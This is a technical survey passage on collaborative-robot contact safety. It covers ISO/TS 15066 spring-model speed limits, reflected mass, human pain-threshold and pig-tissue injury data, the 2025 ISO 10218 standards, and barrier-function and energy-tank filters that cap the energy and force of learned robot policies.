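The preceding designs had energy budgets from about 1 J to more than 20 J, most of which reflected what the task needed. Limits drawn from human injury data depend on the person instead. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues, 2024) reports that the final draft of the current industrial standard allows 0.49 J when a blunt part of a robot hits someone's hand. A 3 kg arm carries that much kinetic energy at 0.57 m/s. To convert a person's pain threshold into a speed limit, an engineer needs a model of the impact and an estimate of the robot's effective mass at the point of contact.

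### From a force on the body to a speed for the robot

ISO/TS 15066, the 2016 specification on contact between robots and workers, models an impact as two masses and a spring. The robot has mass m_R, the body part has mass m_H, and a spring of stiffness k between them represents soft tissue. They approach each other at relative speed v. As the spring compresses, the robot slows down and the body part speeds up, and the force peaks when both move at the same speed. By then, the pair has lost kinetic energy of ½μv², where μ is the reduced mass:

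μ = (1/m_R + 1/m_H)⁻¹

The spring now holds this energy as F²/(2k), so the peak force is

F = v·√(μk)

If the body part can tolerate a force of F_max, the speed limit and the matching energy limit are

v ≤ F_max/√(μk) and E_max = F_max²/(2k)

Benzi and colleagues consider the speed limit too strict because this model assumes a fully inelastic collision, in which the body part absorbs all of ½μv². Most real collisions are partly elastic.

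The specification lists a force limit, a stiffness and a mass for each of twelve body regions. Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi (2023), in *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction Through Variable Impedance Control Based on ISO/TS 15066*, reproduce the list, which includes these regions:

| Body region | Sustained force limit | Stiffness | Effective mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face | 65 N | 75 N/mm | 4.4 kg |
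| Chest | 140 N | 25 N/mm | 40 kg |
| Abdomen | 110 N | 10 N/mm | 40 kg |
| Lower arm | 160 N | 40 N/mm | 2 kg |
| Hand | 140 N | 75 N/mm | 0.6 kg |

A body region with a lower force limit can have a higher speed limit. The abdomen tolerates less force than the chest, but it is softer, so the same robot may approach it about 24% faster.

*Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces* (Svarny, Rozlivek and colleagues, 2022) gives a limit of 280 N for the hand during the first half second of contact, twice the sustained limit. The 1.6 J energy limit for the chest in the later draft also corresponds to about 280 N. For a 10 kg robot and a free hand, the reduced mass is 0.57 kg, so the speed limit is 280/√(0.57 × 75,000), or about 1.36 m/s. For the chest, the reduced mass is 8 kg and the speed limit is 0.63 m/s.

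| Contact | Limit for a 10 kg robot | Limit for a 3 kg robot | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free hand | 1.36 m/s | 1.45 m/s | 6% |
| Chest | 0.63 m/s | 1.06 m/s | 69% |
| Hand trapped against a table | 0.32 m/s | 0.59 m/s | 83% |

The robot's mass hardly affects the force on a free hand, because the hand moves away on impact and the reduced mass is always smaller than the hand's 0.6 kg. The chest is heavier than the robot, so the robot's mass largely determines the force there. An engineer who assumes 10 kg for a robot whose effective mass is 3 kg sets the speed limit near the chest 41% lower than necessary.

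A trapped hand cannot recoil, so the calculation treats its mass as infinite, and the reduced mass μ equals the robot's mass m_R. The speed limit is then equivalent to capping the robot's kinetic energy at E_max. An energy tank that enforces this cap therefore treats every contact as if the body part were trapped. This is very cautious for a free hand. At 1.36 m/s, a 10 kg robot has 9.2 J of kinetic energy, but only 0.52 J goes into compressing the hand.

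The 3 kg arm from the opening chapter, which hit a trapped hand at 1 m/s, would produce a peak force of about 474 N, well over the limit. Its steady push of 100 N would be within the hand's sustained limit of 140 N but above the limit for the face.

The speed in the formula is relative, so the person's own movement counts. A European safety standard assumes that people may approach a machine at up to 1.6 m/s. A hand moving that fast into a stationary 10 kg robot would produce about 330 N, and no limit on the robot's speed could prevent it. Thumm and colleagues, like most designers of such limits, therefore assume that people do not actively move into harmful contact.

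In this model, the force peaks after (π/2)·√(μ/k) seconds, which is about 4 ms for a free hand and 17 to 28 ms for the chest, depending on which of the two robots strikes it. The arm that Thumm and colleagues used took up to 100 ms to react to a contact, which they consider similar to other recent methods. A reaction this slow can limit the sustained force, but the peak depends on the robot's speed just before contact.

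### How heavy the robot is at the point of contact

The mass that a person feels in a collision depends on the arm's posture, the point of contact and the direction of the blow. Suppose a force F pushes on the robot in the direction of a unit vector u. The Jacobian J converts it into joint torques JᵀuF, and the joints accelerate at M⁻¹JᵀuF, where M is the inertia matrix of the arm. The contact point then accelerates along u at uᵀJM⁻¹JᵀuF. Dividing the force by this acceleration gives the reflected mass:

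m_R = 1/(uᵀJM⁻¹Jᵀu)

The 2016 specification also allows the robot's effective mass to be estimated without a model of the arm, as half the total mass of the moving parts plus the payload. Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi describe this estimate as conservative, and Benzi and colleagues say it is too high in most cases.

The shortcut can overestimate or underestimate reflected mass, even for a simple arm. For a uniform rod with a mass of 6 kg and a length of 1 m that turns about a joint at one end, the shortcut gives 3 kg everywhere. The reflected mass for a sideways push is 2 kg at the tip but 8 kg halfway along. For a push along the rod toward the joint, it is infinite because the joint cannot yield in that direction. A real arm comes close to this when fully stretched out. Kirschner, Mansfeld and colleagues (2022) report in *ISO/TS 15066* that, under the specification, users should avoid contact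 in such postures.

For a Franka Emika arm, a common research robot, Kirschner and colleagues obtained 5.5 kg with the shortcut and 2.9 kg with the reflected mass. The shortcut can also give different estimates for the same robot, because manufacturers do not always publish the mass of the moving parts. For the UR10e, an industrial arm, Kirschner and colleagues used 10.9 kg, while Svarny and colleagues assumed moving parts of about 30 kg and got 15 kg. The heavier estimate lowers the speed limit for a trapped hand by about 15%.

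Calculating the reflected mass also requires knowing the direction of the collision, which a robot can rarely predict. In 2022, Steinecker and colleagues proposed averaging the reflected mass over all directions. Thumm and colleagues object that this cannot guarantee safety. As in the rod example, a person may be standing in a direction where the arm's reflected mass is much higher than the average.

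Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi use an impedance controller to make the robot feel lighter. It gives the robot's hand a low virtual mass, which they use in the speed formula instead of the physical mass. In simulations of a three-joint arm and a Franka arm, this allowed higher speeds within the specification's limits. However, a controller can reduce the felt mass only after it has detected the contact and changed the motor torques, and the force on a person's free hand peaks within about 4 ms. The person therefore feels the arm's physical mass at the start of the impact. The method is more plausible for the chest, where the force takes longer to build up.

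### Predicted and measured forces

To check a robot against the limits, an engineer puts an instrument where a body part could be and drives the robot into it. The instrument contains a spring and a layer of damping material that imitate the stiffness of a particular body region. Svarny and colleagues used one that takes 1,000 readings per second and measures forces from 20 to 500 N with an error of at most 3 N. The engineer compares the highest force in the first half second with the impact limit, and the force after that with the sustained limit.

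Kirschner and colleagues used such an instrument to test the speed formula on four commercial robots. In the case they chose, the robot hits a trapped hand and immediately backs away. The 2016 specification defines this case inconsistently. The contact is quasi-static by one definition because the hand cannot recoil, but it also fits the description of transient contact because it is brief.

The choice of definition changes the permitted speed by a factor of three to four. The four robots may move at 1.25 to 1.29 m/s if an engineer treats the contact as transient and uses the mass of a free hand, but at only 0.28 to 0.40 m/s if the engineer treats the hand as immovable. Kirschner and colleagues did not test the higher speeds because they expected forces above the instrument's 500 N maximum.

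The lower speeds should each have produced a peak force of 280 N. The Franka arm came close at 0.40 m/s, with 289 N in the middle of its workspace and 228 N further out. A Techman arm reached 427 N at 0.28 m/s. The Techman result was surprising because the researchers had used the robot's whole mass in the simplified calculation, including parts that do not move, which should have made the predicted force too high.

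Using the more accurate reflected mass made the prediction worse. It raised the Franka arm's speed limit for a trapped hand to 0.55 m/s, at which the arm produced 413 N in the middle of its workspace and 347 N further out. The simpler estimate had apparently worked for this arm because it overstated the mass, which compensated for effects that the formula leaves out. Kirschner and colleagues list contact-detection sensitivity and braking distance among these effects. For a person's back, the formula mostly erred in the opposite direction, predicting over 100 N more than they measured.

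Svarny and colleagues also found cases where the formula was too strict. They recorded 2,250 collisions with two collaborative robots and one conventional industrial robot, with and without soft protective pads. In some settings, the robot could move at up to four times the prescribed speed and still stay within the impact limit. The pads lowered the peak force by about 40% when the struck object could move away.

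The formula for the speed limit can also include the energy that a pad absorbs. A pad with a stiffness of 3,000 N/m that compresses by 16 mm absorbs 0.38 J. For a UR10e and a trapped hand, including this energy raises the speed limit from 0.26 to 0.35 m/s.

Svarny and colleagues also put the sustained limit of 140 N into the formula, which gives speed limits of 0.13 m/s without the pad and 0.26 m/s with it. This is a cautious rule of thumb, but it does not limit how hard the robot presses after impact.

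Since the formula can be wrong in either direction, a suitable speed has to be found by measurement, which takes time. Kirschner and colleagues needed about 0.87 hours for one contact point and one body part. Three contact points and two body parts would take 5.2 hours, and every change to the robot's workplace requires new tests. The researchers recommend publishing maps of measured forces for each robot, so that engineers can start near the right speed.

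The procedure suits a robot that repeats the same path. A learned policy can reach the same person from many directions and in many postures, so a few measured points cover little of what it might do. An engineer would have to test the worst posture the policy can reach, or set a speed limit low enough for every posture.

### Pain thresholds from volunteers

The force limits for blunt contact come mainly from the onset of pain, which researchers can measure in volunteers without injuring them. This approach assumes that a collision begins to hurt before it causes even a mild injury, as Park, Han and colleagues (2019) state in *Assessment of pressure pain thresholds in collisions with collaborative robots*. They built a collision device and tested 90 Korean men at 15 body sites, measuring three times at each.

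Han, Park and colleagues studied sustained contact in *Assessment of Pain Onset and Maximum Bearable Pain Thresholds* (2022). They pressed a hand-operated probe against 29 parts of the body in 40 healthy men and recorded when the pressure became painful and when it became unbearable. Their later study of impacts, *Evaluation of force pain thresholds to ensure collision safety* (2024), again measured the force at which pain begins.

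For *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions*, Behrens, Pliske and colleagues (2022) tested 112 people with impacts and pinching, using blunt and semi-sharp surfaces. They describe most limits in the 2016 specification as preliminary because those limits rest on unverified data from a literature survey. Thumm and colleagues conclude that later experiments seem to confirm the limits for blunt contact with a trapped body part, but note that results vary widely between studies.

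The permitted speed is proportional to the force threshold, and the permitted energy to its square. If one study finds a threshold 20% lower than another, the speed limit falls by 20% and the energy limit by 36%. Near a free hand, the pain data matter more than the mass model, because using 10 kg instead of 3 kg for the robot's mass changes the speed limit by only 6%.

Researchers also disagree about whether pain is the right measure. A limit based on pain is cautious for blunt contact and spares workers discomfort as well as injury. However, Kirschner and colleagues point out that pain thresholds do not show how severe an injury could be, which a risk assessment has to consider. One contact above the pain limit might cause a bruise, while another might cause a fracture.

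### Edges, trapped hands and pig tissue

Researchers cannot ethically test how easily a sharp edge cuts a volunteer, so they use animal tissue. *Towards Unconstrained Collision Injury Protection Data Sets* (2024) describes an experiment with two pendulums, one representing a robot and the other a human hand and arm. The hand was a pig's foot, which has similar skin and structure to a human hand, and it could swing away when an edged object struck it. The chance of injury differed clearly between the parts representing the fingers and those representing the back of the hand.

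According to Thumm and colleagues, *Towards Safe Robot Use with Edged or Pointed Objects* (2024), an earlier study of trapped tissue, found that sharp and edged objects damage skin at levels the standard permits. In the pendulum tests, serious skin injuries occurred only at 5 to 20 times the impact speed that caused them in trapped tissue, or 25 to 400 times the energy for a robot of fixed mass.

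Thumm and colleagues derived energy limits from these experiments and took the blunt limits from ISO's final draft. The table gives the speeds at which a 3 kg robot carries the permitted energy.

| Surface that strikes the hand | Trapped hand | Free hand |
|---|---|---|
| Blunt | 0.49 J (0.57 m/s) | 0.49 J (0.57 m/s) |
| Thin sheet | 0.11 J (0.27 m/s) | 0.9 J (0.77 m/s) |
| Wedge | 0.05 J (0.18 m/s) | 2.0 J (1.15 m/s) |
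| Edge | 0.02 J (0.12 m/s) | 0.375 J (0.50 m/s) |

For a trapped hand, the energy limit for contact with an edge is about 1/25 of the limit for a blunt surface. In the spring model, the edge limit of 0.02 J corresponds to a force of 55 N, less than half the 140 N that the specification allows for sustained blunt contact. A robot that handles knives, screwdrivers or sheet metal can therefore meet the blunt-contact limits and still cut someone.

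The limits for a free hand seem to allow a wedge four times as much energy as a blunt surface. This is because the blunt limits mark the onset of pain, whereas the sharp ones mark damage to the skin. A wedge that strikes a free hand with 2 J may hurt considerably without damaging the skin. Preventing pain as well as injury would require the lower limit.

For the sharp surfaces, the free-hand limits are 8 to 40 times the trapped-hand limits. This is at the lower end of the range implied by the speed ratio, so Thumm and colleagues do not use the whole margin. However, they extrapolate the trapped limits from hand tissue to the arm, chest and face.

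*Energy-Based Injury Protection Database* (2026) reports 1,080 tests in which objects struck free-moving pig tissue, some at an angle so that they sheared along the skin. Shearing impacts consistently took more energy to cause an injury than perpendicular ones, so limits based on perpendicular impacts are conservative for glancing ones, at least for the angles tested. The study recommends validation on humans and tests at more angles. Tests on dead tissue also cannot measure pain or healing.

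### Looking up a speed in injury data

A robot can look up its speed limit instead of calculating it from a force limit with a spring model. Haddadin and colleagues introduced this approach in 2012 and called it the safe motion unit. As Thumm and colleagues describe it, the controller finds the direction of a possible collision from the person's position and the point on the robot most likely to hit them. It then calculates the robot's reflected mass in that direction and looks up the speed limit for that mass, which is based on injury data. If the robot is moving faster than the limit, the controller slows it down. The controller repeats these steps in every control cycle.

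Injury data have the advantage that they need not follow the formula. An experimenter drops or swings a known mass at a known speed and records whether an injury occurs, so the result already includes the effects of tissue, bone and the object's shape. Kirschner and colleagues favour limits based on such data because a controller can regulate the robot's speed directly, whereas force and pressure depend on the properties of both robot and person and are hard to predict.

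The method assumes that the person stands still and that the location and direction of contact are known in advance, but a robot often lacks this information. If the controller calculates an effective mass of 2 kg for a sideways blow but the person is standing in front of the outstretched arm, the permitted speed is far too high. The injury data must also match the object the robot is holding, because a table for a blunt gripper does not apply to a knife.

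When the assumptions hold, the gain in speed is large. Thumm and colleagues recorded six people at five tasks, such as stacking blocks and driving screws, and simulated how far a robot would get along its path under different rules. With a version of the safe motion unit adapted to the study's energy limits, the robot covered 83% of the distance it would have covered unrestricted, compared with 38.5% under a fixed speed limit of 0.25 m/s. The people worked beside a stationary robot, so the recordings do not show how they would have reacted to a moving one.

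### What the 2025 standards cover

ISO 10218 is the main safety standard for industrial robots. Part 1 covers the robot, and Part 2 covers the complete application, including the tool, the workpiece and the program. New editions of both appeared in February 2025 and incorporated the rules on human contact from ISO/TS 15066. The Robot Report's *ISO 10218 industrial robot safety standard receives major overhaul* (2025) also lists new classes of robot with their own safety requirements and test methods, rules on cybersecurity, and guidance on grippers and other tools that used to be in a separate document.

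In ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025), the limits for transient and quasi-static contact are in an informative annex, which offers guidance. The annex on testing an application against these limits is also informative, while the one on calculating a safe separation distance is normative, meaning that its content is required. The main text calls for verification of the biomechanical limits, but a manufacturer has more freedom in choosing the figures than in calculating a distance.

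The final draft of Part 2 also contained a simpler option that treats any contact below 0.25 m/s as safe. Thumm and colleagues criticise it because heavy robots exceed the force limits even at that speed, and because it is valid only for blunt surfaces. According to the spring model, a robot moving at 0.25 m/s keeps the peak force on a trapped hand below 280 N only if its reflected mass is under 17 kg. To stay within the 0.02 J limit for an edge, its reflected mass would have to be under 0.64 kg, which is lower than that of practically any robot arm. The draft gave no force limits for sharp contact.

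The ISO standard excludes places accessible to the public or non-working adults, as well as the healthcare and household uses mentioned earlier, so it covers only working adults. A robot that passes objects to a child, a hospital patient or a customer in a shop is therefore outside its scope, even if the same arm complies with it in a factory. If an arm is mounted on a mobile base, the standard covers the arm but not the hazards of the base's motion.

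The 2019 and 2022 Korean studies by Park, Han and their colleagues tested only men and provide no direct figures for women, children or frail older people, so the limits may be unsuitable for these groups. A child's hand is lighter and recoils more easily, which lowers the force of an impact, but this doesn't help when the hand is trapped. The bathing benchmark by He and colleagues set force limits at about a fifth of the industrial limits for sustained contact.

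Robots in the home fall under a different standard, ISO 13482. Its 2014 edition covers personal care robots, such as household helpers and devices that support a person's movements. ISO's robotics committee has drafted a revision that extends it to service robots generally. A company that sells the same arm for factories and homes therefore has to assess it under both standards, and passing the factory assessment does not show that the arm is safe around a toddler.

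## Filters that enforce energy and force limits

Designers can take a limit from injury data, such as 0.49 J for a blunt blow to the hand, but a learned policy can command any speed or force. A safety filter can enforce the limit with a barrier function, which turns a limit on the robot's state into a limit on its next command.

### The nearest permitted command

Let ξ be the state of the robot, u the command, and ξ̇ = f(ξ) + g(ξ)u the equation of motion. As before, the barrier function h(ξ) is zero on the border of the safe set and positive inside, so the robot cannot leave the set if h never falls while it is zero. A filter that waited for the border would have to change the command abruptly, so the usual condition already limits how fast h may fall inside the set:

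ḣ ≥ −γh

With γ = 10 per second, h can fall by about 10% in 10 ms. It can approach zero but never cross it. A larger γ delays the correction to the policy's actions but makes it sharper.

The command enters ḣ linearly, since ḣ = ∇h·(f + gu). The filter can therefore find its output with a quadratic program, an optimisation problem with a squared cost and linear constraints:

minimise ‖u − u_ref‖² subject to ∇h·(f + gu) ≥ −γh

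Here u_ref is the policy's command, which the filter passes unchanged if it meets the condition.

For a position limit, the command does not appear in ḣ, because torque changes a joint's acceleration and only later its position. A higher-order barrier function applies the condition first to h and then to ḣ + ph, where p is a positive constant. The result is

ḧ + 2pḣ + p²h ≥ 0

which makes the robot start braking before it reaches the limit.

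### A kinetic-energy limit on one joint

To cap kinetic energy, take h = E_max − ½q̇ᵀMq̇. If the controller compensates for gravity separately, the power balance derived earlier gives

ḣ = −q̇ᵀτ_c − ẋᵀF + q̇ᵀDq̇

The motor torque τ_c appears directly, so the ordinary condition is enough. In free motion F is zero, and friction can only help, so the filter needs to ensure that

q̇ᵀτ_c ≤ γ(E_max − ½q̇ᵀMq̇)

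This is a power limit that shrinks as the kinetic energy approaches its cap.

The 6 kg, 1 m rod from the earlier example turns about a joint at one end. Its inertia about that joint is 2 kg·m², so its kinetic energy at ω rad/s is ω² joules. A 1 J cap therefore limits the tip to 1 m/s. The table shows what the filter does with γ = 10 when the policy commands a constant 5 N·m and the rod swings horizontally without friction.

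| Speed | Kinetic energy | Power allowed | Torque applied |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 rad/s | 0.25 J | 7.5 W | 5.0 N·m |
| 0.8 rad/s | 0.64 J | 3.6 W | 4.5 N·m |
| 0.9 rad/s | 0.81 J | 1.9 W | 2.1 N·m |
| 1.0 rad/s | 1.00 J | 0 W | 0 N·m |
| 1.2 rad/s, after a push | 1.44 J | −4.4 W | −3.7 N·m |

In the last row, a person has pushed the rod beyond the limit, and the filter brakes it.

### When a person pushes the robot out of the safe set

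Recovery is harder when one barrier function limits both position and speed. Shaw Cortez, Verginis and Dimarogonas (2020), in *Safe, Passive Control for Mechanical Systems with Application to Physical Human-Robot Interactions*, examine the function

h = k·c(q) − ½q̇ᵀMq̇

where c(q) is positive inside the permitted region and k is a constant. The robot must slow down as it nears the edge. They point out that the standard filter breaks down once someone has pushed the robot outside.

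For example, suppose the rod's permitted range is 1 rad to either side, with c = 1 − q² and k = 1 J. If a person pushes it to 1.1 rad, h is −0.21 J, and the barrier condition with γ = 10 requires h to rise at 2.1 J/s. While the rod is at rest, no torque can make h rise, so the program has no solution. If the rod drifts outward at 0.01 rad/s, the filter requires a torque of 212 N·m inward. If it drifts inward at the same speed, the required torque is 208 N·m outward, so even a slight tremor of the person's hand would reverse the torque.

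Shaw Cortez and colleagues replace the program with a formula. Well inside the safe set, the robot follows the original command. Outside the set, the filter compensates for gravity and adds a spring-like torque back toward it, which is 2.2 N·m for the rod at 1.1 rad. In a narrow band at the border, the filter blends the two. They prove that the robot is passive outside the set. Inside, it is only as passive as the controller or policy that supplies the commands.

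They tested the method on a six-joint arm at 500 Hz. When the original controller's path led out of the region, the arm stayed inside except for an instant, which they attribute to noise and slow sampling. A person then pushed the arm out of the region and through a singular posture, in which the hand cannot move in some direction, and the controller brought it back. When the person moved the arm too fast within the region, it resisted. They did not report the forces on the person.

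### When limits conflict

Passivity conflicts with a position limit when the robot needs energy to obey the limit. Suppose a hand moves at 0.5 m/s toward a stationary 3 kg arm. To keep its distance by retreating at the same speed, the arm needs 0.375 J of kinetic energy. If its tank holds only 0.1 J, no command can satisfy both the distance limit and the energy budget, so the designer must decide in advance which one to relax.

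Zhang, Li and Figueroa (2024), in *Constrained Passive Interaction Control*, present a controller that can give up passivity to keep the robot within posture limits. It uses an optimization program to compute the torques closest to those of a passive controller, subject to these limits. Joint limits and self-collision are hard constraints, but the constraints on outside obstacles and singular postures can be relaxed if the program has no solution otherwise. They tested the controller in simulation and on a physical seven-joint arm. The self-collision limit comes from a neural network trained to separate colliding postures from free ones, so the guarantee applies to the learned boundary, which may differ from the true one.

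This order of priorities protects the machine first. If someone pushes the arm toward a joint limit to free a trapped hand, the arm will stop yielding near the limit.

Lawan, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Critical Adaptive Impedance Control via Nonsmooth Control Barrier Functions*, instead relax the torque limits. For a joint moving toward its limit q_max, their barrier function is

h = 1 − (q/q_max)ˡ − q̇/q̇_max

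where l is an even number. With l = 2, the joint may move at 75% of its top speed halfway to the limit, but at only 19% when it has covered 90% of the distance. Because speed appears in h itself, the filter needs no higher-order condition. A heavy penalty discourages the program from exceeding a torque limit unless it has no other way to respect the joint limits. This works when the torque limit is a precaution, but if it is the most the motor can produce, a strong push can still drive the joint past its limit. Their tests were simulations.

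### Tanks that cap kinetic energy

A filter based on a kinetic-energy barrier needs the arm's inertia matrix to calculate the energy. Benzi and colleagues avoid this requirement with an energy tank that accounts for all the motors' work. In free motion, an arm that starts at rest with 1.6 J available in the tank can never have more than 1.6 J of kinetic energy, whatever its mass.

A person pushing the arm can add kinetic energy, so the controller subtracts that energy from the tank and credits the tank with any energy the person takes out of the arm. If the tank is already at its lower threshold, a temporary damper removes the incoming energy. Handling contact this way requires measuring the external force. When a different body part becomes nearest, the controller changes the energy cap by moving the tank's lower threshold.

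In one simulation, a seven-joint arm moved first near a person's chest, with an energy cap of 1.6 J, and then near the shoulder, with a cap of 2.5 J. ISO's formula gives corresponding speed limits of 0.29 and 0.37 m/s. The arm exceeded both speeds for part of the motion while staying within the energy caps. Later, it had to move more slowly than 0.37 m/s because its posture and the motion of its other joints had already brought it to 2.5 J, so a speed limit for the hand alone would have allowed too much energy.

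The simulation switched only from the lower cap to the higher one. Switching the other way is harder. If the arm has 2.5 J when the cap drops to 1.6 J, it is 0.9 J over the limit, and setting the motor force to zero does not remove the excess. Removing 0.9 J within one 1 ms step would take 900 W of braking. A barrier condition with γ = 10 would start with 9 W of braking and bring the energy down gradually. Benzi and colleagues list a formal proof for the switching phase as future work.

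Friction is another difficulty because the model of the arm omits it. A real arm moving at 0.2 m/s against 5 N of friction loses 1 W as heat. Unless a separate controller compensates for the friction, this loss drains the tank, and a tank holding 1.6 J would empty in 1.6 s even if the arm never came near the cap. A filter that recalculates kinetic energy from the current speed does not accumulate such errors, but any error in the inertia matrix directly affects its cap.

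### Tanks that also cap power

*A Novel Safety Aware Energy Tank Formulation Based on Control Barrier Functions* combines an energy tank with control barrier functions. The tank has two states, its energy s and the rate ṡ at which that energy changes. One barrier function, ṡ + P_max, keeps the outgoing power below P_max, and another, s − ε, keeps the energy above a lower threshold ε. The power command changes s only through ṡ, so the energy limit needs the higher-order condition. A quadratic program finds the permitted power closest to the power the task requires, and the controller scales its force to match.

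The researchers tested this tank on a seven-joint arm at 500 Hz. In the first test, the arm pressed down with 10 N and suddenly lost contact. Without the tank, the arm accelerated until it hit the table. With 0.5 J available and a power limit of 0.6 W, it slowed and stopped. In a test with variable stiffness, an ordinary tank cut the force abruptly when it ran out of energy, and peak power was about twice as high as with the new tank.

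A third test capped kinetic energy at 0.5 J by recalculating the power limit at every step as the remaining energy margin divided by the step length. With a margin of 0.1 J and a 2 ms step, this allows 50 W, whereas the barrier condition with γ = 10 would allow only 1 W. The kinetic energy stayed below its cap, but the power briefly exceeded its limit several times. According to the paper, this happened because the barrier function assumes a constant limit, while this one changed at every step.

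### Why force is harder to limit

A filter with a barrier function based on force does not slow the robot as it approaches contact, because the force is still zero and the margin is the full limit. After contact, the force may rise within milliseconds.

For a contact with stiffness k and compression δ, the force is kδ and the barrier function is h = F_max − kδ. Torque does not appear in its first derivative, so the filter needs the higher-order condition. Dividing by k gives

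δ̈ ≤ p²(F_max/k − δ) − 2pδ̇

The permitted acceleration therefore depends on F_max/k, the compression at which the force reaches its limit. For a limit of 20 N and a stiffness of 10,000 N/m, this compression is 2 mm. A 3 kg arm that arrives at 0.25 m/s has 0.094 J of kinetic energy. The contact can absorb 0.02 J over those 2 mm, so the motors must remove the rest with an average braking force of 37 N. At 1 m/s, they would need 740 N.

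The surface's stiffness is rarely known in advance. If the filter estimates force from position and assumes 1,000 N/m, it permits 2 cm of compression. On a surface of 10,000 N/m, the same compression would produce 200 N. A force sensor corrects the estimate, but only after the force has begun to rise.

The contact force's response to the command may also change abruptly. In rigid contact, either the gap between two bodies is zero or the force between them is zero. When an upward force on a 10 g box slowly increases, the floor's force on the box falls by the same amount until the box lifts off at about 0.1 N. After that, the floor's force stays at zero. The slope jumps from −1 to 0 at liftoff, so a linear prediction made on one side of that point is wrong on the other.

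### Predicting force through smoothed contact

*Safety-Critical Control for Smoothed Implicit Contact Dynamics* (Lee, Kim and Sloth, 2026) makes the contact force differentiable by requiring that force times gap equal a small positive constant κ. The force then rises smoothly as two bodies approach, instead of appearing only at contact. With κ = 10⁻⁴ N·m, the force is 0.25 N at a gap of 0.4 mm. A smaller κ approximates rigid contact more closely.

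At each step, their filter calculates the force the original command would produce and how that force changes with small changes in the command. The quadratic program uses the resulting linear prediction to require that the next force margin, F_max minus the force, be at least 5% of the present one.

In a test with a box and a force limit of 0.25 N, only one of four κ values, 10⁻⁴, kept the force within the limit. Larger values led to violations, and so did smaller ones, even though a smaller κ reduces the prediction error.

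Force equals κ divided by the gap, so halving κ halves the force if the gap stays the same. But the filter and the motion also respond to the change in κ, which can change the gap. If κ halves and the gap shrinks to 40% of its former size, the force rises by 25%. The filter often brings the force close to its limit, where the predicted margin is tiny and even a small error in the wrong direction causes a violation. Across 20 values of κ in four simulated systems, the safe range differed from system to system, so a value that works in one test may fail in another. For the box, the violations fell in an intermediate band of κ values.

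Lee and colleagues therefore choose κ from trial simulations near the force limit and add a fixed safety margin based on how far the prediction fell short in those trials. The table gives the peak forces, in newtons for the pressed box.

| Simulated system | Limit | No filter | Standard filter | Filter with added margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box pressed on a surface | 0.25 | 0.3033 | 0.2502 | 0.2497 |
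| Box pushed along a surface | 0.245 | 0.3249 | 0.2450 | 0.2450 |
| Box tipped over an edge | 0.9 | 1.0890 | 0.9026 | 0.8851 |
| Hopping robot | 1.3 | 1.4017 | 1.3117 | 1.2225 |

The standard filter removed most of the excess force but still exceeded the limits by less than 1%. With the added margin, there were no violations, and the tipping and hopping tasks, which had failed with the standard filter, succeeded.

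These forces come from the smoothed model, so they do not show what would happen in real contact. Lee and colleagues derive, but do not test, a further margin to cover the difference between the model and real contact. It equals the effective mass times the range of possible speeds after contact, divided by the time step. For an arm with an effective mass of 3 kg, a speed range of 0.1 m/s and a time step of 10 ms, the margin would be 30 N. That is more than a force limit of 20 N, so a usable guarantee would need a tighter estimate.

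### Fingertip forces in a grasp

Force limits are easier to apply when the robot is already touching the object and commands torque directly. In *Learning Stable In-Grasp Manipulation in a Non-Dropping Action Space*, Doan, Arita and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated hand to move and turn objects between its fingertips. The learned policy sets the gains for a controller based on grasping theory, and a filter adjusts them so that each fingertip presses hard enough to hold the object without damaging it.

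The filter estimates the fingertip forces from the joint torques, assuming that the fingers barely accelerate. Because this model is crude, Doan and colleagues set stricter limits. The program also includes a slack variable, which lets a force exceed its limit for a large penalty, so the filter always returns a command.

With the filter, the hand dropped no objects while learning to turn them. A policy trained with neither the filter nor the grasping controller dropped 3,138, but this comparison cannot separate the effects of the two. A fairer test kept the controller and replaced the filter with a penalty in the reward. That policy reached about 33 successes in a row before its training became unstable, compared with 44 with the filter, and it also learned to release objects briefly and catch them again.

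The drop counts mainly test the lower force limit. Doan and colleagues do not report how often a fingertip exceeded the upper limit, so the results are weak evidence that the filter would protect a fragile object.

### From an energy cap to a force limit in ContactRL

In *ContactRL*, Mulkana, Yu and colleagues (2025) limit force by capping kinetic energy. Their robot picks small objects, such as screws, from a person's open palm, where the gripper may touch the skin. They set the limit at 50 N and describe higher forces as uncomfortable.

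Their policy chooses small displacements of the gripper, and the robot carries them out with position control. The training reward includes 500 points for reaching the object and, by the published formula, twice the difference between 50 N and the contact force. A contact of 60 N subtracts 20 points, and the penalty would cancel the bonus only at 300 N. The force term still had a large effect in simulation. A policy rewarded only for reaching the hand exceeded 50 N in 52% of runs, compared with 13% after they added the force term. Adding further terms for smooth motion and a slower final approach reduced the rate to 0.2%.

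That final policy succeeded in about 87% of simulated runs, compared with 33% and 56% for two established methods that treat the force limit as a constraint during learning. The method that reached 56% had the same violation rate as ContactRL, so ContactRL's advantage over it was in completing the task more often.

On the physical robot, a shield limits kinetic energy to 0.30 J. For an assumed mass of 0.93 kg, this corresponds to a speed limit of 0.80 m/s, and the shield scales down any faster command. Twelve people took part in 360 handovers with five objects. The measured force stayed below 10 N throughout and below 7 N in 95% of trials.

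Mulkana and colleagues argue that the energy cap guarantees a force below 50 N however stiff the person's hand is. This is not true under the spring model in ISO's specification, where 0.30 J produces no more than 50 N on a trapped hand only if the hand's stiffness is below about 4,200 N/m. ISO's figure for the hand is 75,000 N/m. The table gives the model's predicted peak force at the shield's speed limit.

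| Effective mass of the robot | Free hand | Trapped hand |
|---|---|---|
| 0.93 kg, as the shield assumes | 133 N | 212 N |
| 3 kg | 156 N | 381 N |

All four values exceed 50 N, but only the last exceeds ISO's impact limit of 280 N. The assumed mass also seems low for an arm and gripper. Limiting the force on a trapped hand of that stiffness to 50 N would require an energy cap of 0.017 J, which a 0.93 kg robot reaches at 0.19 m/s.

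The low forces in the handovers probably had little to do with the shield. In the same model, a peak of 10 N on a free hand corresponds to a speed of about 6 cm/s and less than 1% of the permitted energy. The learned policy and the careful set-up are more likely explanations for the gentle contact. The gripper often missed its target by several centimetres in separate reaching tests, and some participants moved their hands slightly to help it. Mulkana and colleagues compared runs with and without the shield only in simulation, where they plotted energy and speed but not force.

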